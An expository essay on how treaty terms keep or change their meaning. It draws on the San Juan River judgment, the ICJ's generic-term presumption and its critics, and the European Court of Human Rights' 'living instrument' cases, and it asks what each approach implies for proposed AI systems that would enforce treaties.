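# Fixed and Evolving Meaning in Treaties Enforced by AI

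## What does it mean for a treaty term to change, and why does it matter for an AI enforcer?

An 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the San Juan River for purposes of *comercio*, or commerce. A century and a half later, the two states were in court over whether that word covers tourist boats.

Treaties are written agreements by which states bind themselves under international law. Many stay in force for decades, and some, like the 1858 treaty, have no end date. Meanwhile, people start using the same words for new things, so a lawyer reading an old treaty has to ask whether a term keeps the meaning it had at signing or takes the meaning it has when the treaty is applied. Djeffal (2016), in *Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation*, traces the discussion back to Gentili and Grotius, jurists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.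 Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, attributes the problem to the form of treaties, which tend to "freeze" the law at the moment of adoption, whereas customary law grows out of what states do and accept as binding, and so changes with them.

Legal researchers have proposed AI systems that would read a treaty and enforce it. An AI enforcer is a system that decides whether conduct complies with a treaty and then acts on that decision. It has to interpret every term it applies, and a term's meaning may have changed since the states signed the treaty.

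### The rules for reading a treaty

Lawyers interpreting a treaty start from Articles 31 and 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The United Nations' register lists 119 parties to the convention, but the two articles also apply to other states because they reflect customary law. The International Court of Justice applied them as customary law in its *Navigational and Related Rights* judgment (2009) on the San Juan dispute, although Nicaragua had never joined the convention and the treaty in dispute was 111 years older than the convention.

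Article 31(1) requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and to give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Ordinary meaning is what a competent reader would take the words to mean, not what one negotiator privately had in mind. Object and purpose is what the parties were trying to achieve, which a preamble often sets out. Lawyers derive a principle of effectiveness from good faith and purpose together, under which they prefer a reading that gives a clause effect to one that gives it none.

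Article 31(2) defines context as the treaty's whole text, including its preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any instrument that one or more of them made on that occasion and the others accepted as related to the treaty.

Article 31(3) adds three things that an interpreter must take into account together with the context:

- a subsequent agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it;
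- subsequent practice in applying the treaty, provided that it establishes the parties' agreement on the meaning (proving such agreement is a difficult matter with its own tests);
- any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

Under Article 31(4), a term takes a special meaning if the parties intended one. For example, states can define "vessel" to include aircraft.

Article 32 covers supplementary means of interpretation. It lists the preparatory work (drafts and negotiating records) and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. The list is not exhaustive, and lawyers also include practice shared by only some of the parties. An interpreter may always use such material to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the term ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd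 or unreasonable result.

Neither article settles which year's ordinary meaning counts. The context in Article 31(2) and the negotiating records in Article 32 date from around the time of signing, so they tend to favour the meaning at that time. Later agreements and practice tend to favour a later meaning. The articles give no date for the relevant rules of international law. Two lawyers can therefore follow the articles faithfully and still disagree about the tourists, because one uses the 1858 meaning of *comercio* and the other uses today's.

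### Reading a term and changing it

The frozen meaning of a term is the meaning it had when the parties concluded the treaty. Lawyers call reading a term this way contemporaneous or static interpretation. In 1952, for example, the International Court of Justice interpreted the word "dispute" in an 1836 treaty by looking at what the word had meant in Morocco when the treaty was concluded.

Evolutive interpretation, also called "evolutionary" or "dynamic" interpretation, is reading a term by its meaning when the treaty is applied, where that differs from its meaning at signing. The standard example is the court's choice of the present-day sense of *comercio*, which includes tourists. Binder stresses that such a reading must still fall within what the states originally consented to and within the limits of the treaty's wording.

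A modification goes past that limit and changes the obligation itself. President Cleveland of the United States, as arbitrator in 1888, found that the San Juan treaty gave Costa Rica no right to navigate the river with warships. Suppose the two governments had later let Costa Rican warships through year after year, and had both come to regard this as a right. Nobody could call that a reading of "commerce". (Article 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* has a narrower use of "modify", for a deal by which some of the parties to a multilateral treaty change it among themselves alone.)

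Formal amendment changes a treaty's text. Costa Rica and Nicaragua could have signed a protocol adding the word "tourism" to their article. Article 40 supplies a default procedure for treaties with many parties. Every contracting state must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in deciding on it and negotiating it. The amendment does not bind an existing party that does not join it.

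Lawyers firmly distinguish between interpreting a treaty and modifying it, and the International Court of Justice declared in 1950 that its duty was to interpret treaties, not to revise them. But the distinction can be hard to draw in practice. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council without any change to the article of the UN Charter that gives the seat to the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics. Binder explains this as an interpretation that went beyond the literal words on the basis of good faith and the treaty's purpose. One could equally well call it an unwritten amendment. Either way, an AI system relying only on the Charter's text would have found no seat for Russia.

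Meaning drift is any change over time in how people or machines apply a treaty term, whether or not the parties agreed to it. The phrase is neutral, so an observer can use it before anyone has decided how to classify the change.

### The intertemporal rule

A different rule about time often appears in the same arguments. It comes from a 1928 arbitration under the Permanent Court of Arbitration, in which the Swiss jurist Max Huber decided whether the island of Palmas, near the Philippines, belonged to the United States or the Netherlands. The United States claimed it through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in 1898 and whose title rested on discovery. The Netherlands claimed to have exercised sovereignty there since at least 1677, under agreements with local princes.

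In the *Island of Palmas Case*, Huber held that a judge assesses the act that created a right by the law in force when the right arose, but that the right's continued existence "shall follow the conditions required by the evolution of the law." Discovery might once have been enough to give Spain a title. But since the middle of the eighteenth century, international law had increasingly required occupation to be effective, and Huber saw no sense in applying that requirement only at acquisition. A state had to maintain its title by continuous and peaceful display of authority, and on that basis he awarded the island to the Netherlands.

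This rule identifies the law that governs a right at a given date, which is a separate matter from what a word in a treaty means. The meaning of an old word was not Huber's main problem, since he noted that no instrument recognized by both states explicitly settled the island's position. The headnote to the award in the United Nations' *Island of Palmas case* (1928) accordingly lists the intertemporal law and the use of later practice in interpretation as separate points.

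The San Juan treaty illustrates the gap. Under the first part of the rule, the treaty is valid because the law of 1858 made it so. Under the second, the question is whether Costa Rica's right of navigation still meets the conditions of modern law. Even if it does, neither part settles whether *comercio* includes carrying tourists. The first part can be used to argue for frozen meaning and the second for evolutive interpretation, which suggests that the rule does not decide between them. An AI enforcer would need to determine first whether an obligation is in force and then, separately, what its terms cover.

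### Two forms of AI enforcer

The most developed proposal is *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI. It concerns AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many steps without detailed instruction), particularly those that states deploy for military, economic or intelligence work. A treaty-following agent would loyally carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that breaches a designated treaty. The idea extends an earlier proposal for "law-following AI" in domestic law. It appeals to states because each could trust the others' agents to comply without inspecting everything those agents do.

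The paper sketches how the check might run. Before it accepts a goal or takes an action, the agent writes out a chain of reasoning:

1. It looks for treaty issues in the goal or in the planned steps.
2. It picks out a provision that the plan might breach and works through the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and it ranks the interpretations.
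4. It estimates whether the risk of a breach is within the range the parties have accepted.
5. It refuses, or it goes ahead.

The question of dates arises at the second step. By default, the agent would use Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention at this step, and the paper goes through them provision by provision. (The United States has signed but never ratified the convention, though its State Department has described it as a codification of existing law.) In describing Article 32, the paper mentions using negotiating records to resolve ambiguity or absurdity, but not to confirm a meaning. An agent whose specification followed this description would never check a clear-looking reading against those records.

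*Treaty-Following AI* treats the treaty as legally binding on the states and as a technical constraint on the agent. The agent's interpretations serve as an internal compliance check and have no authority over anyone else. Drift in those interpretations would therefore change what the agent's government does under the treaty without itself changing the law, though the other parties may care more about what the government does.

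Instead of using separate national agents, the parties could share one system that applies a single reading to everybody. The paper stops short of proposing a central enforcer, but it suggests a certified server to which every state's agents would regularly connect. The server could randomly audit the agents' legal judgments against those of a certified third-party agent, or supply the treaty constraints directly.

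No AI system enforces a treaty in either form. The paper, whose evidence runs to 2025, describes the agents of that time as too brittle and unreliable for the job. Agents have since become much more capable, so the missing legal and institutional parts now seem at least as big an obstacle as the technical ones.

### Why the date matters more for a machine

Applying a treaty's text requires interpreting it. Dörr and Schmalenbach's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012), a standard commentary, explains that a person who applies a rule must already have some understanding of its scope, so interpretation is part of application. The same holds for a machine, so engineers cannot avoid the question of changing meaning by having the system simply apply the text. If they don't specify which date's meaning to use, the system will still use the meaning from some date, probably whichever one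 dominates the text it learned from.

Courts also work under conditions that slow drift in a treaty's meaning. They rule on one dispute at a time, after the event, with both states present, and they publish their reasons. A treaty-following agent would decide before the event and mostly unobserved, and *Treaty-Following AI* estimates that each agent would make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. At that rate, a slightly shifted reading could become routine before any diplomat heard of it.

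National agents carry a further risk. According to the paper, governments are likely to want agents that give some weight to their own side's interests when several readings are defensible. Each state's agents could then drift toward readings that favor that state. A shared system removes this divergence, but a single error in it affects every party at once, and states have a reason to compete for control of its settings.

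Suppose that twenty states agree to ban AI training runs above 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic) and to require "meaningful human supervision" of automated AI research, in which AI systems design and run the experiments. The subject is realistic. *Treaty-Following AI* lists limits on uncontrollably rapid automated research as something states might agree on, and says that breaches inside a state's own networks could go a long time without political consequences.

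Only an amendment or some other modification could change the number from 10^26 to 10^27, but the meaning of the words around it can change more easily. If developers later build a model by training an existing one further, somebody has to decide whether that is a new training run or a continuation of the old one. A frozen reading would go by what engineers called a training run when the states signed. No theory of interpretation can fix the ban if methods improve until 10^25 operations produce the kind of system the parties feared. The ban would then fail to serve its purpose even though its meaning had not changed.

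"Meaningful human supervision" is much more exposed to change. Suppose that at signing, a researcher in each of the twenty states approves every experiment before it starts. Six years later, AI systems in fourteen of the states run thousands of experiments overnight, and each morning a researcher reads a summary written by another AI system. Researchers in the other six states still approve each experiment. An enforcer that keeps the frozen meaning, and takes prior approval to be part of it, finds fourteen states in breach. An enforcer that reads the term evolutively has to decide whether the phrase, as people now use it, covers reading a morning summary. If all twenty states had recorded an agreement that summaries suffice, Article 31(3)(a) would require the enforcer to take it into account, but it has only the conduct of fourteen states and the silence of six. If researchers in the fourteen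 states stop opening the summaries, they are no longer supervising at all, and those states are in breach under either reading unless all twenty have agreed to change the obligation.

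## When do international courts let a treaty term's meaning move?

In its 2009 judgment on the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice decided a question about tourist boats and stated a general rule for when a court should give an old treaty term its present-day meaning. Lawyers still disagree about that rule, and two judges in the case reached the same result on tourist boats without using it.

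### The dispute over *con objetos de comercio*

Article VI of the 1858 treaty gives Nicaragua exclusive sovereignty over the river and Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation on the lower river, where the Costa Rican bank forms the border for about 140 kilometers. The right covers navigation *con objetos de comercio*, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica". Only the Spanish text is authoritative, and the two governments disagreed about the meaning of both *objetos* and *comercio*.

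*Objetos* can mean things or purposes. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would limit the right to boats carrying goods for sale. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The court chose Costa Rica's translation mainly on grammar, because nobody would speak of "articles of trade with Nicaragua". Other evidence supported this reading. Article VIII of the treaty uses *objetos* to mean purposes, and an unratified 1857 treaty between the two states uses a different phrase for goods, *artículos de comercio*. In 1887 both governments gave President Cleveland English translations that read "for the purposes of commerce". All of this evidence dates from within thirty years of signing, and the court could use it without a theory of changing meaning.

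*Comercio* was harder to interpret. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant buying and selling goods, and that only this original meaning was faithful to the drafters. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a good profit, but said that people did not then call this commerce. Costa Rica argued for a very wide meaning, citing nineteenth-century editions of the Spanish Royal Academy's dictionary, whose second definition of *comercio* is communication and dealings between peoples. On that basis it claimed that villagers had a right to visit each other by boat and that officials had a right to bring them health care, schooling and security.

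The court accepted neither reading. Costa Rica's would have made nearly every trip on the river commerce, so the treaty's words would have limited nothing. The court also rejected Nicaragua's view that the 1858 meaning had to prevail, and it refused to read the right narrowly just because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty.

### The presumption that a term evolves

The court agreed with Nicaragua that an interpreter starts from what the parties jointly intended when they made the treaty. But it described two situations in which today's meaning can still count. In the first, the parties' later practice shows that they have tacitly agreed to depart from their original intention. In the second, the parties intended from the start to give a term "a meaning or content capable of evolving, not one fixed once and for all", so a court that applies today's meaning is carrying out their original intention.

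The court cited no document from 1858 that showed such an intention. It presumed one. As a general rule, it held, an interpreter must presume that the parties intended an evolving meaning when two conditions hold:

- they used a generic term, and so must have been aware that its meaning was likely to change;
- they made the treaty for a very long period, or it is "of continuing duration".

The court applied the present meaning of "commerce" for two reasons. It considered the term generic because "commerce" refers to a class of activity. The treaty also has no end date, grants the right in perpetuity, and settled a border, which states normally intend to be permanent.

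The court held that the present meaning of *comercio* would govern even if the word had meant something else in 1858, but it did not find that the meaning had changed. It reasoned that carrying people can be commercial "nowadays" if the carrier does it for profit, and its test was whether somebody pays the boat operator more than a token price. It cited no dictionary, trade agreement or other source for the present meaning.

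The judges agreed unanimously that the right covers paying passengers, including tourists. It does not cover pleasure craft, passengers who travel free, police boats or most other vessels on government business. The court still allowed the roughly 450 people living on the Costa Rican bank to use the river for essential needs, such as getting to school or to a doctor, and allowed official Costa Rican boats to bring them essential services. It inferred those rights from the treaty as a whole, especially the decision to put the border on the riverbank, rather than from a broader meaning of "commerce".

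Nicaragua also benefited from the passage of time. The court accepted environmental protection as a legitimate reason for Nicaragua to regulate the boats, although it thought the parties could never have anticipated that reason in 1858.

### Two judges who did without the presumption

Skotnikov (2009), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, accepted that Costa Rica could carry tourists but objected to the court's reasoning. He saw no evidence that either state had intended an evolving meaning. Two states can use a generic word in a perpetual treaty and still intend a right whose content is fixed at signing. He also thought Nicaragua was unlikely to have granted, against its own interest, a right that would expand by itself. He relied on the *Wimbledon* judgment of 1923, about the Kiel Canal, in which the court's predecessor held that a limit on sovereignty should be read narrowly in case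 of doubt.

Skotnikov then looked at evidence of what *comercio* meant in 1858. The Royal Academy's 1852 dictionary mainly defined it as buying, selling and exchanging things. An 1868 commercial treaty between the two states dealt only with goods, and an 1897 award on the same border described the right as an outlet for importing and exporting goods. He concluded that the parties had most likely meant trade in goods.

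That did not settle the case for Skotnikov, who also considered what the two states had done since. Costa Rican operators had been taking tourists on the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had never protested, although it had repeatedly protested about police boats. Nicaragua had also applied its own regulations to the tourist boats, and in 1994 the two tourism ministers had signed an understanding about tourism in the border zone. Skotnikov inferred that the states now agreed that Costa Rica had the right to carry tourists. The majority had described this kind of tacit agreement in general terms but did not rely on it.

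Gilbert Guillaume sat as a judge ad hoc, appointed by one of the parties for this case alone. In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (2009), he pointed out that parties seldom state whether a term's meaning is fixed, so a court has to make a presumption. He doubted that the court had picked the right one. It could instead have presumed that the law in force at signing shaped the parties' intentions, since future law could not have done so, or it could have followed *Wimbledon*.

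But Guillaume did not believe Nicaragua's account of what *comercio* meant in 1858 either. Boats have carried both people and goods since ancient times. In the mid-nineteenth century, emigrants from the eastern United States crossed Nicaragua by the San Juan to reach California, and boatmen charged them for the journey. He was therefore inclined to think that the drafters had meant to include paid passenger transport all along, and he saw no reason to treat tourists differently from other passengers. If he was right, the meaning of *comercio* had not needed to change.

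These approaches agree about the tourists only because the facts happened to support all of them. Skotnikov would have had no agreement to rely on if Nicaragua had protested at the first tourist boat, and Guillaume would have lost his best evidence if the river had carried only cargo in 1858. The court's presumption would still have applied in either case, because it depends on the kind of word and the kind of treaty, not on what anybody did. That makes the presumption easy to apply, but it is also why Skotnikov accused the court of applying its earlier case law mechanically.

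### From Namibia to the trade cases

The earlier case law goes back to the court's 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa had administered Namibia under the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), which called the well-being and development of the peoples in such territories a "sacred trust". The court held that these concepts were "by definition evolutionary" and that the parties must be taken to have accepted this. It concluded that the trust's ultimate goal was self-determination and independence for Namibia's people, which the Covenant's drafters may never have considered.

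In 1971 the court did not ask whether the terms were generic or how long the treaty was to last. Sondre Torp Helmersen suggests in the European Journal of Legal Studies (2013) that this was because the choice of words was enough to show that the parties expected change. Nobody can apply a term like "well-being" without making a value judgment, and drafters know that later generations will make their own. Words like "commerce" do not depend on values in this way, so a court needs a further reason to think that the parties meant them to evolve.

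The court found a reason to let a term's meaning change in the *Aegean Sea* case (1978). Greece wanted it to rule on a dispute with Turkey over the continental shelf, the seabed beyond a state's territorial waters. For jurisdiction, Greece relied on a 1928 treaty for settling disputes peacefully. When it joined that treaty in 1931, however, it had excluded disputes about its "territorial status". Greece argued that the exclusion could not cover the continental shelf, because the idea was unknown at the time. The court replied that "territorial status" was a generic term and that the treaty was of a very general kind and of continuing duration, so it presumed that the term's meaning changed as the law did. The exclusion therefore covered the continental shelf, and the court had no jurisdiction.

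A 1951 arbitration seemed to support a fixed meaning. The ruler of Abu Dhabi had granted an oil company rights in 1939 over certain lands, islands and "sea waters". The arbitrator held that the grant did not include the continental shelf, because the modern concept was unknown in 1939. Helmersen recounts that the court distinguished this case in *Aegean Sea*. Someone who parts with valuable property presumably means to transfer only what he has at that time, whereas a state that excludes a whole category of disputes presumably means to exclude whatever later falls within it.

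The court may have been too quick in 2009 to call this reasoning about a reservation "fully transposable" to the terms of a treaty. Nicaragua granted a right in 1858, as the ruler of Abu Dhabi did, whereas Greece was holding something back. The comparison with Abu Dhabi is not exact, since the ruler could hardly have meant to sell a seabed right that nobody had yet thought of, while Nicaragua already had the whole river. Still, the court itself distinguished grants from reservations in 1978, which gives some support to Skotnikov's doubts.

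The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which heard appeals in trade disputes, has also used evolutive interpretation. *US–Shrimp* (1998) concerned an American ban on importing shrimp caught by methods that killed sea turtles. World trade rules contain an exception for measures that conserve "natural resources", and the parties disagreed about whether living creatures count. According to Helmersen, the Appellate Body's evolutive reading decided this question.

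*China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009) concerned China's 2001 commitment on "sound recording distribution services". The parties disagreed about whether a "sound recording" was the physical object, such as a disc, or the recorded sound itself. The Appellate Body based its answer on ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also commented on evolving meaning, but Helmersen finds that these comments did not decide the case. The commitment was only eight years old at the time, so technical terms can cause disputes even in recent treaties.

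### Cases that kept the original meaning

Courts have also refused to let a term's meaning change. In *US Nationals in Morocco* (1952), the court had to interpret "dispute" in an 1836 treaty that gave American consuls jurisdiction over certain cases in Morocco. One argument was that the word ordinarily referred only to civil cases. The court instead followed Moroccan usage in 1836, which also covered criminal cases, so the original meaning was the wider one. Evolutive readings therefore do not necessarily expand obligations, despite their reputation for doing so.

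Most of the other examples are about borders. In the *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* case (1999), the court interpreted an 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany. The English text placed a boundary at the "centre of the main channel" of a river, and the German text used *Thalweg*. By the 1990s these terms no longer meant the same thing, but people had used them interchangeably in 1890, so the court treated them as equivalent. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), the court read "the mouth" of the river Ebeji as the single mouth the parties had in mind. Arbitrators took a similar approach in 1994 to a "water-parting" between Argentina and Chile, and in 2002 to the names and other expressions in the old treaties on the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia.

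Helmersen explains the border cases with a distinction from the philosophy of language. "The mouth of the Ebeji" is a singular reference, which picks out one particular thing, while "commerce" is a generic reference to an open class. People who refer to one particular thing rarely want later changes in usage to make their words refer to another. Judge Higgins made a related point in *Kasikili/Sedudu* when she denied that "the main channel" was a generic term.

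The distinction matters more than a treaty's intended duration. States make border treaties to last, but a border that moved when the meanings of words changed would be of little use to them. The 1858 treaty was a border treaty, so the words that fix the line should presumably keep their original meaning, even though "commerce" in the same treaty takes its present one.

In a 1989 arbitration between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, the tribunal similarly reached different results for two maritime zones under a single agreement, in which France and Portugal had drawn a maritime boundary in 1960. As Guillaume describes the award, the tribunal held that the agreement did not divide exclusive economic zones, because no such zones existed in 1960. But the continental shelf did exist then as a legal concept, and lawyers already knew that its outer limit could move, so the agreement applied to the shelf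 as later law defined it.

The Morocco case fits this pattern badly. "Dispute" names a class just as "commerce" does, and Guillaume cites the case as one where the court rejected the presumption, though the court did not state the presumption until 1978 and may not have considered it earlier. The court seems to have been swayed by good evidence of what "dispute" meant locally in 1836. Helmersen concludes that the court will not construct an evolving intention where a fixed one is evident, or where the circumstances make an evolving one implausible. This is sensible, but the Morocco case is hard to reconcile with the one on *comercio*, where Skotnikov also had good evidence of the word's meaning in 1858 and did not persuade the majority.

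### Problems with "generic"

The court has never properly defined a generic term. It came closest when it said that "commerce" refers to a class of activity, and it inferred from this that the parties must have expected the meaning to change. Helmersen shows that the inference fails. "Lions" also refers to a class, and that class gains members whenever lions are born, but the meaning of the word doesn't change. He finds the same flaw in *Aegean Sea*, where the court also described "rights" as a generic term that evolves. States create new rights and old ones lapse, but all of them are rights in the original sense.

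A court that applies an unchanged meaning to new facts is not interpreting the treaty evolutively. Guillaume took this approach to the tourists, whom he saw as new members of the old class of paying passengers. Some disputes that seem to be about changing meaning may disappear once someone establishes how broad the original meaning was.

Helmersen would prefer a third condition, so that interpreters would presume an evolving meaning only if some change was more likely than not when the parties made the treaty. He accepts that this condition is not in the court's case law. Judge Higgins came closest, since she defined a term as generic only if the parties expected its content to change. The condition would address Skotnikov's complaint that nobody had shown what the parties expected. It would also make the rule much harder to apply, because interpreters would have to reconstruct the expectations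 of negotiators who died a century ago.

Helmersen also argues that evolutive interpretation can resolve vagueness but not ambiguity. A vague word has one meaning with unclear edges, while an ambiguous word has several meanings, and the reader has to work out which one the writer intended. His example of ambiguity is "gay", which once mainly meant light-hearted and now mainly means homosexual. Drafters can often foresee that the edges of a vague term will shift, and the shifted meaning usually resembles the old one. But they can hardly foresee that a word will acquire an unrelated sense, and it would be absurd to presume that they agreed to it in advance.

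The San Juan judgment fits this division. The court used the text and documents of the period to resolve whether *con objetos* meant things or purposes, which was an ambiguity. For *comercio*, which was vague at the edges, it used the present meaning. The trade rulings also fit, since Helmersen classes "natural resources" as vague and "sound recording" as ambiguous.

An interpreter may not always be able to tell whether a term is ambiguous or vague. Costa Rica's dictionary gave *comercio* two numbered senses, trade and dealings between peoples, which looks like ambiguity. "Sound recording" could also be described as a single vague term whose scope changed when music was no longer distributed only on discs. Helmersen's distinction rules out the worst uses of evolutive interpretation, but in less clear cases two competent lawyers may classify the same word differently and so reach different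 results.

The rule also covers only whether a meaning may change, not what the new meaning is or where a court should look for it. This helps explain why the court's account of modern "commerce" is so brief.

### Whose intention?

Critics have complained that the presumption produces fictional intentions, because if nobody in 1858 thought about whether *comercio* would evolve, the parties had no intention on the matter for the court to discover. Bjorge (2014), in *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention*, offers the fullest defense of the court. He argues that states are bound by treaties because they consented to them, so all treaty interpretation is a search for their common intention. By this he means the intention an interpreter arrives at by applying the Vienna Convention's articles properly and in good faith, not the negotiators' private thoughts.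 On this view, evolutive interpretation is an ordinary part of treaty interpretation that gives effect to what the parties agreed when they agreed to something that could develop.

Bjorge supports this with an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A congressman votes for a constitutional amendment requiring equal protection of people's fundamental interests. He does not consider education a fundamental interest, so he believes segregated schools would remain lawful. His intention can be described abstractly, as protecting whatever interests really are fundamental, or concretely, as protecting the interests he believes are fundamental. A court that abolishes segregated schools serves the abstract intention and defeats the concrete one. Both descriptions are true, so the court cannot use history alone to choose between them. Bjorge gives priority to the abstract intention.

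In the San Juan dispute, the abstract intention might be to let Costa Rica use the river commercially, and the concrete intention to let its boats carry goods. On Bjorge's view, letting the boats carry tourists fulfils the bargain. He adds that good faith protects the parties' legitimate expectations. If both states expected the right to evolve over time, a state that insisted on the 1858 meaning would be trying to change the deal.

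This answers the charge that evolutive interpretation is disguised revision only if the parties really did agree to something open-ended, which it does not show. Bjorge concedes that his definition of intention is close to circular, because he defines it as whatever correct interpretation produces. He also says he assumes, with Dworkin and the legal scholar George Letsas, that abstract intentions matter more than concrete ones. Dworkin and Letsas developed the idea for the US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which promise to protect people from their own governments. It works well for Namibia's "sacred trust", whose purpose was the welfare of a third party. But a right of navigation is a bargain between two states, and Nicaragua's concrete understanding of what it was giving up was arguably part of that bargain.

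In *A Note on Bjorge’s The Evolutionary Interpretation of Treaties*, Crawford praises the clarity of Bjorge's account but complains that the court reads terms evolutively when it hardly needs to and declines when the text favors doing so. The evolutive reading in the San Juan case may have been unnecessary, if Guillaume was right about what the term meant in 1858.

Lawyers also differ about how far the 2009 rule reaches. Lathrop's case report, *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2010), treats the court's reading of Article VI as mattering little beyond the two states. The Council of Europe, by contrast, has cited the rule as confirming the European Court of Human Rights' practice of reading its own convention as a "living instrument". The 2009 judgment states the rule in general terms and does not limit it to rivers or borders.

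### The test as a series of questions

The court has never set out its approach as a checklist, but one can assemble a rough version from the cases. Besides applying the presumption, an interpreter may find other evidence that the parties intended a term to evolve, as the court did in *Namibia*. In the *Iron Rhine* arbitration (2005), the tribunal let the meaning of an 1839 treaty between Belgium and the Netherlands evolve so that the treaty would remain effective in light of its purpose. Without such evidence, the original meaning is the natural default. The handbook chapter *The Interpretation of Treaties over Time* describes reading terms by their meaning at signing as the main principle, but accepts that some terms make legal sense only if they evolve.

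The order below is a reconstruction. It includes Helmersen's point about ambiguity, which the court has followed in practice but has not stated as a rule.

| | Question | If yes | If no | Does it need judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the treaty state whether the term's meaning is fixed or can change? | Follow the treaty | Continue | Rarely |
| 2 | Have all the parties since agreed on a meaning, in writing or through practice? | Apply that meaning | Continue | Yes, if practice is the only evidence |
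| 3 | Does the term have separate senses? | Choose one from the text and context, then continue | Continue | Yes |
| 4 | Would the meaning at signing and today's meaning give different answers in this case? | Continue | Give the answer they share | Yes |
| 5 | Does the term name a class, as opposed to a particular thing? | Continue | Go to 7 | Sometimes |
| 6 | Did the parties make the treaty for a very long or unlimited time? | Presume an evolving meaning and go to 8 | Go to 7 | Only if the treaty has an end date |
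| 7 | Does anything else show that the parties meant the term to evolve, such as its dependence on values or the treaty's purpose? | Continue | Keep the meaning at signing | Yes |
| 8 | Does other evidence show that they meant it to stay fixed? | Keep the meaning at signing | Apply today's meaning | Yes |
| 9 | If today's meaning applies, does it cover the conduct and still leave the term some limits? | The term covers the conduct | The term does not cover it | Yes |

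An AI enforcer could answer questions 1 and 6 largely by looking up the answers, and could often answer question 5 from the wording. The court's presumption rests on these questions, so a machine could apply the presumption itself quite reliably.

The generic-term test leaves much open in the imagined treaty on AI research. Suppose the treaty has no end date and does not define "meaningful human supervision". The phrase names a class of activity, so the presumption favors its present meaning. But when the twenty states signed, all of them required a researcher to approve every experiment. One lawyer will treat this as evidence that they meant to fix prior approval as the standard. Another will say it was just how people supervised experiments that year. Even if the second lawyer is right, an enforcer cannot tell from the test whether reading a morning summary counts as supervision.

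## How does the European Court of Human Rights decide that a right has changed?

The generic-term test does not specify where a judge should look for a term's present-day meaning. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg looks in the current laws of European states. The court hears complaints, mostly from individuals, that a government has breached the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), a treaty between the members of the Council of Europe. Since the 1970s it has called the convention a "living instrument", which judges must read in the light of present-day conditions.

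### Three strokes of the birch

The doctrine comes from *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978), a European Court of Human Rights case from the Isle of Man, a British Crown dependency with its own parliament and courts. In March 1972 a juvenile court there sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch because he and three other boys had assaulted a senior pupil who had reported them for taking beer into school. Seven weeks later, after he lost an appeal, two policemen held him over a table with his trousers down while a third hit him, leaving him sore for about a week and a half.

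Article 3 of the convention bans torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". The court found that the birching was neither torture nor inhuman, so it had to decide whether the punishment was degrading. Any criminal sentence humiliates people to some extent, so the judges required humiliation beyond the usual level. They found that the birching met this standard because the violence was official. The state had ordered strangers to beat a boy who was entirely in their power, which violated his dignity and physical integrity. By six votes to one, the judges held that the United Kingdom, which is internationally responsible for the island, had violated Article 3.

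The island's Attorney-General had argued that birching did not outrage local opinion, and there was good evidence for this. In 1977 the island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep the punishment for violent crime, and 31,000 of roughly 45,000 voters had signed a petition to keep it. The court replied that islanders might think the birch a good deterrent because it degraded people. It added that the convention is a living instrument, and that the court could not help being influenced by "commonly accepted standards" in the penal policy of the member states.

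The judges never set out what those standards were. Later, when considering whether the island had special local needs, they remarked that the great majority of member states apparently did not use judicial corporal punishment, but they gave no number. The doctrine may not have been necessary, because the argument from dignity doesn't depend on a date. A judge could have made it in 1950, two years after England, Wales and Scotland abolished the punishment.

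Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, dissented. He accepted that modern opinion had turned against corporal punishment but thought the court had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that people may consider a punishment undesirable because it fails to deter, or because it brutalizes those who carry it out, without considering it degrading. He believed people had not generally thought corporal punishment degrading for young offenders. He admitted that his own schooling might influence his view. Boys there had often preferred a beating to copying out 500 lines on a summer evening, and he could not remember one who felt degraded.

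His experience at school is weak evidence of whether birching degrades a boy held down by policemen, but his logical point applies to every survey of national laws. A survey shows what states have done, but not whether they did it because of the concept in the treaty. For example, a state may have given up birching because it did not reduce crime, without taking any view on what "degrading" means.

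### Counting laws in the Bayatyan case

The European Court of Human Rights had become much more exact by the time it decided *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011). Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness, told the Armenian authorities in 2001 that his conscience did not allow him to serve in the army, and offered to do civilian service instead. Armenia had no such service, and its courts sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, of which he served about ten and a half months.

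Article 9 of the convention protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but does not mention military service. Article 4 bans forced labor but exempts military service and, "in countries where they are recognised", the substitute service of conscientious objectors. The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen complaints for the court, inferred from those words that each state could choose whether to recognize objectors. It first ruled against an objector in 1966 and last did so in 1995. A chamber of the court followed the commission in 2009 and ruled against Bayatyan by six votes to one. In 2011 the Grand Chamber reheard the case and ruled for him by sixteen votes to one.

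The Grand Chamber's survey covered the member states that had ever had compulsory military service, and gave dates:

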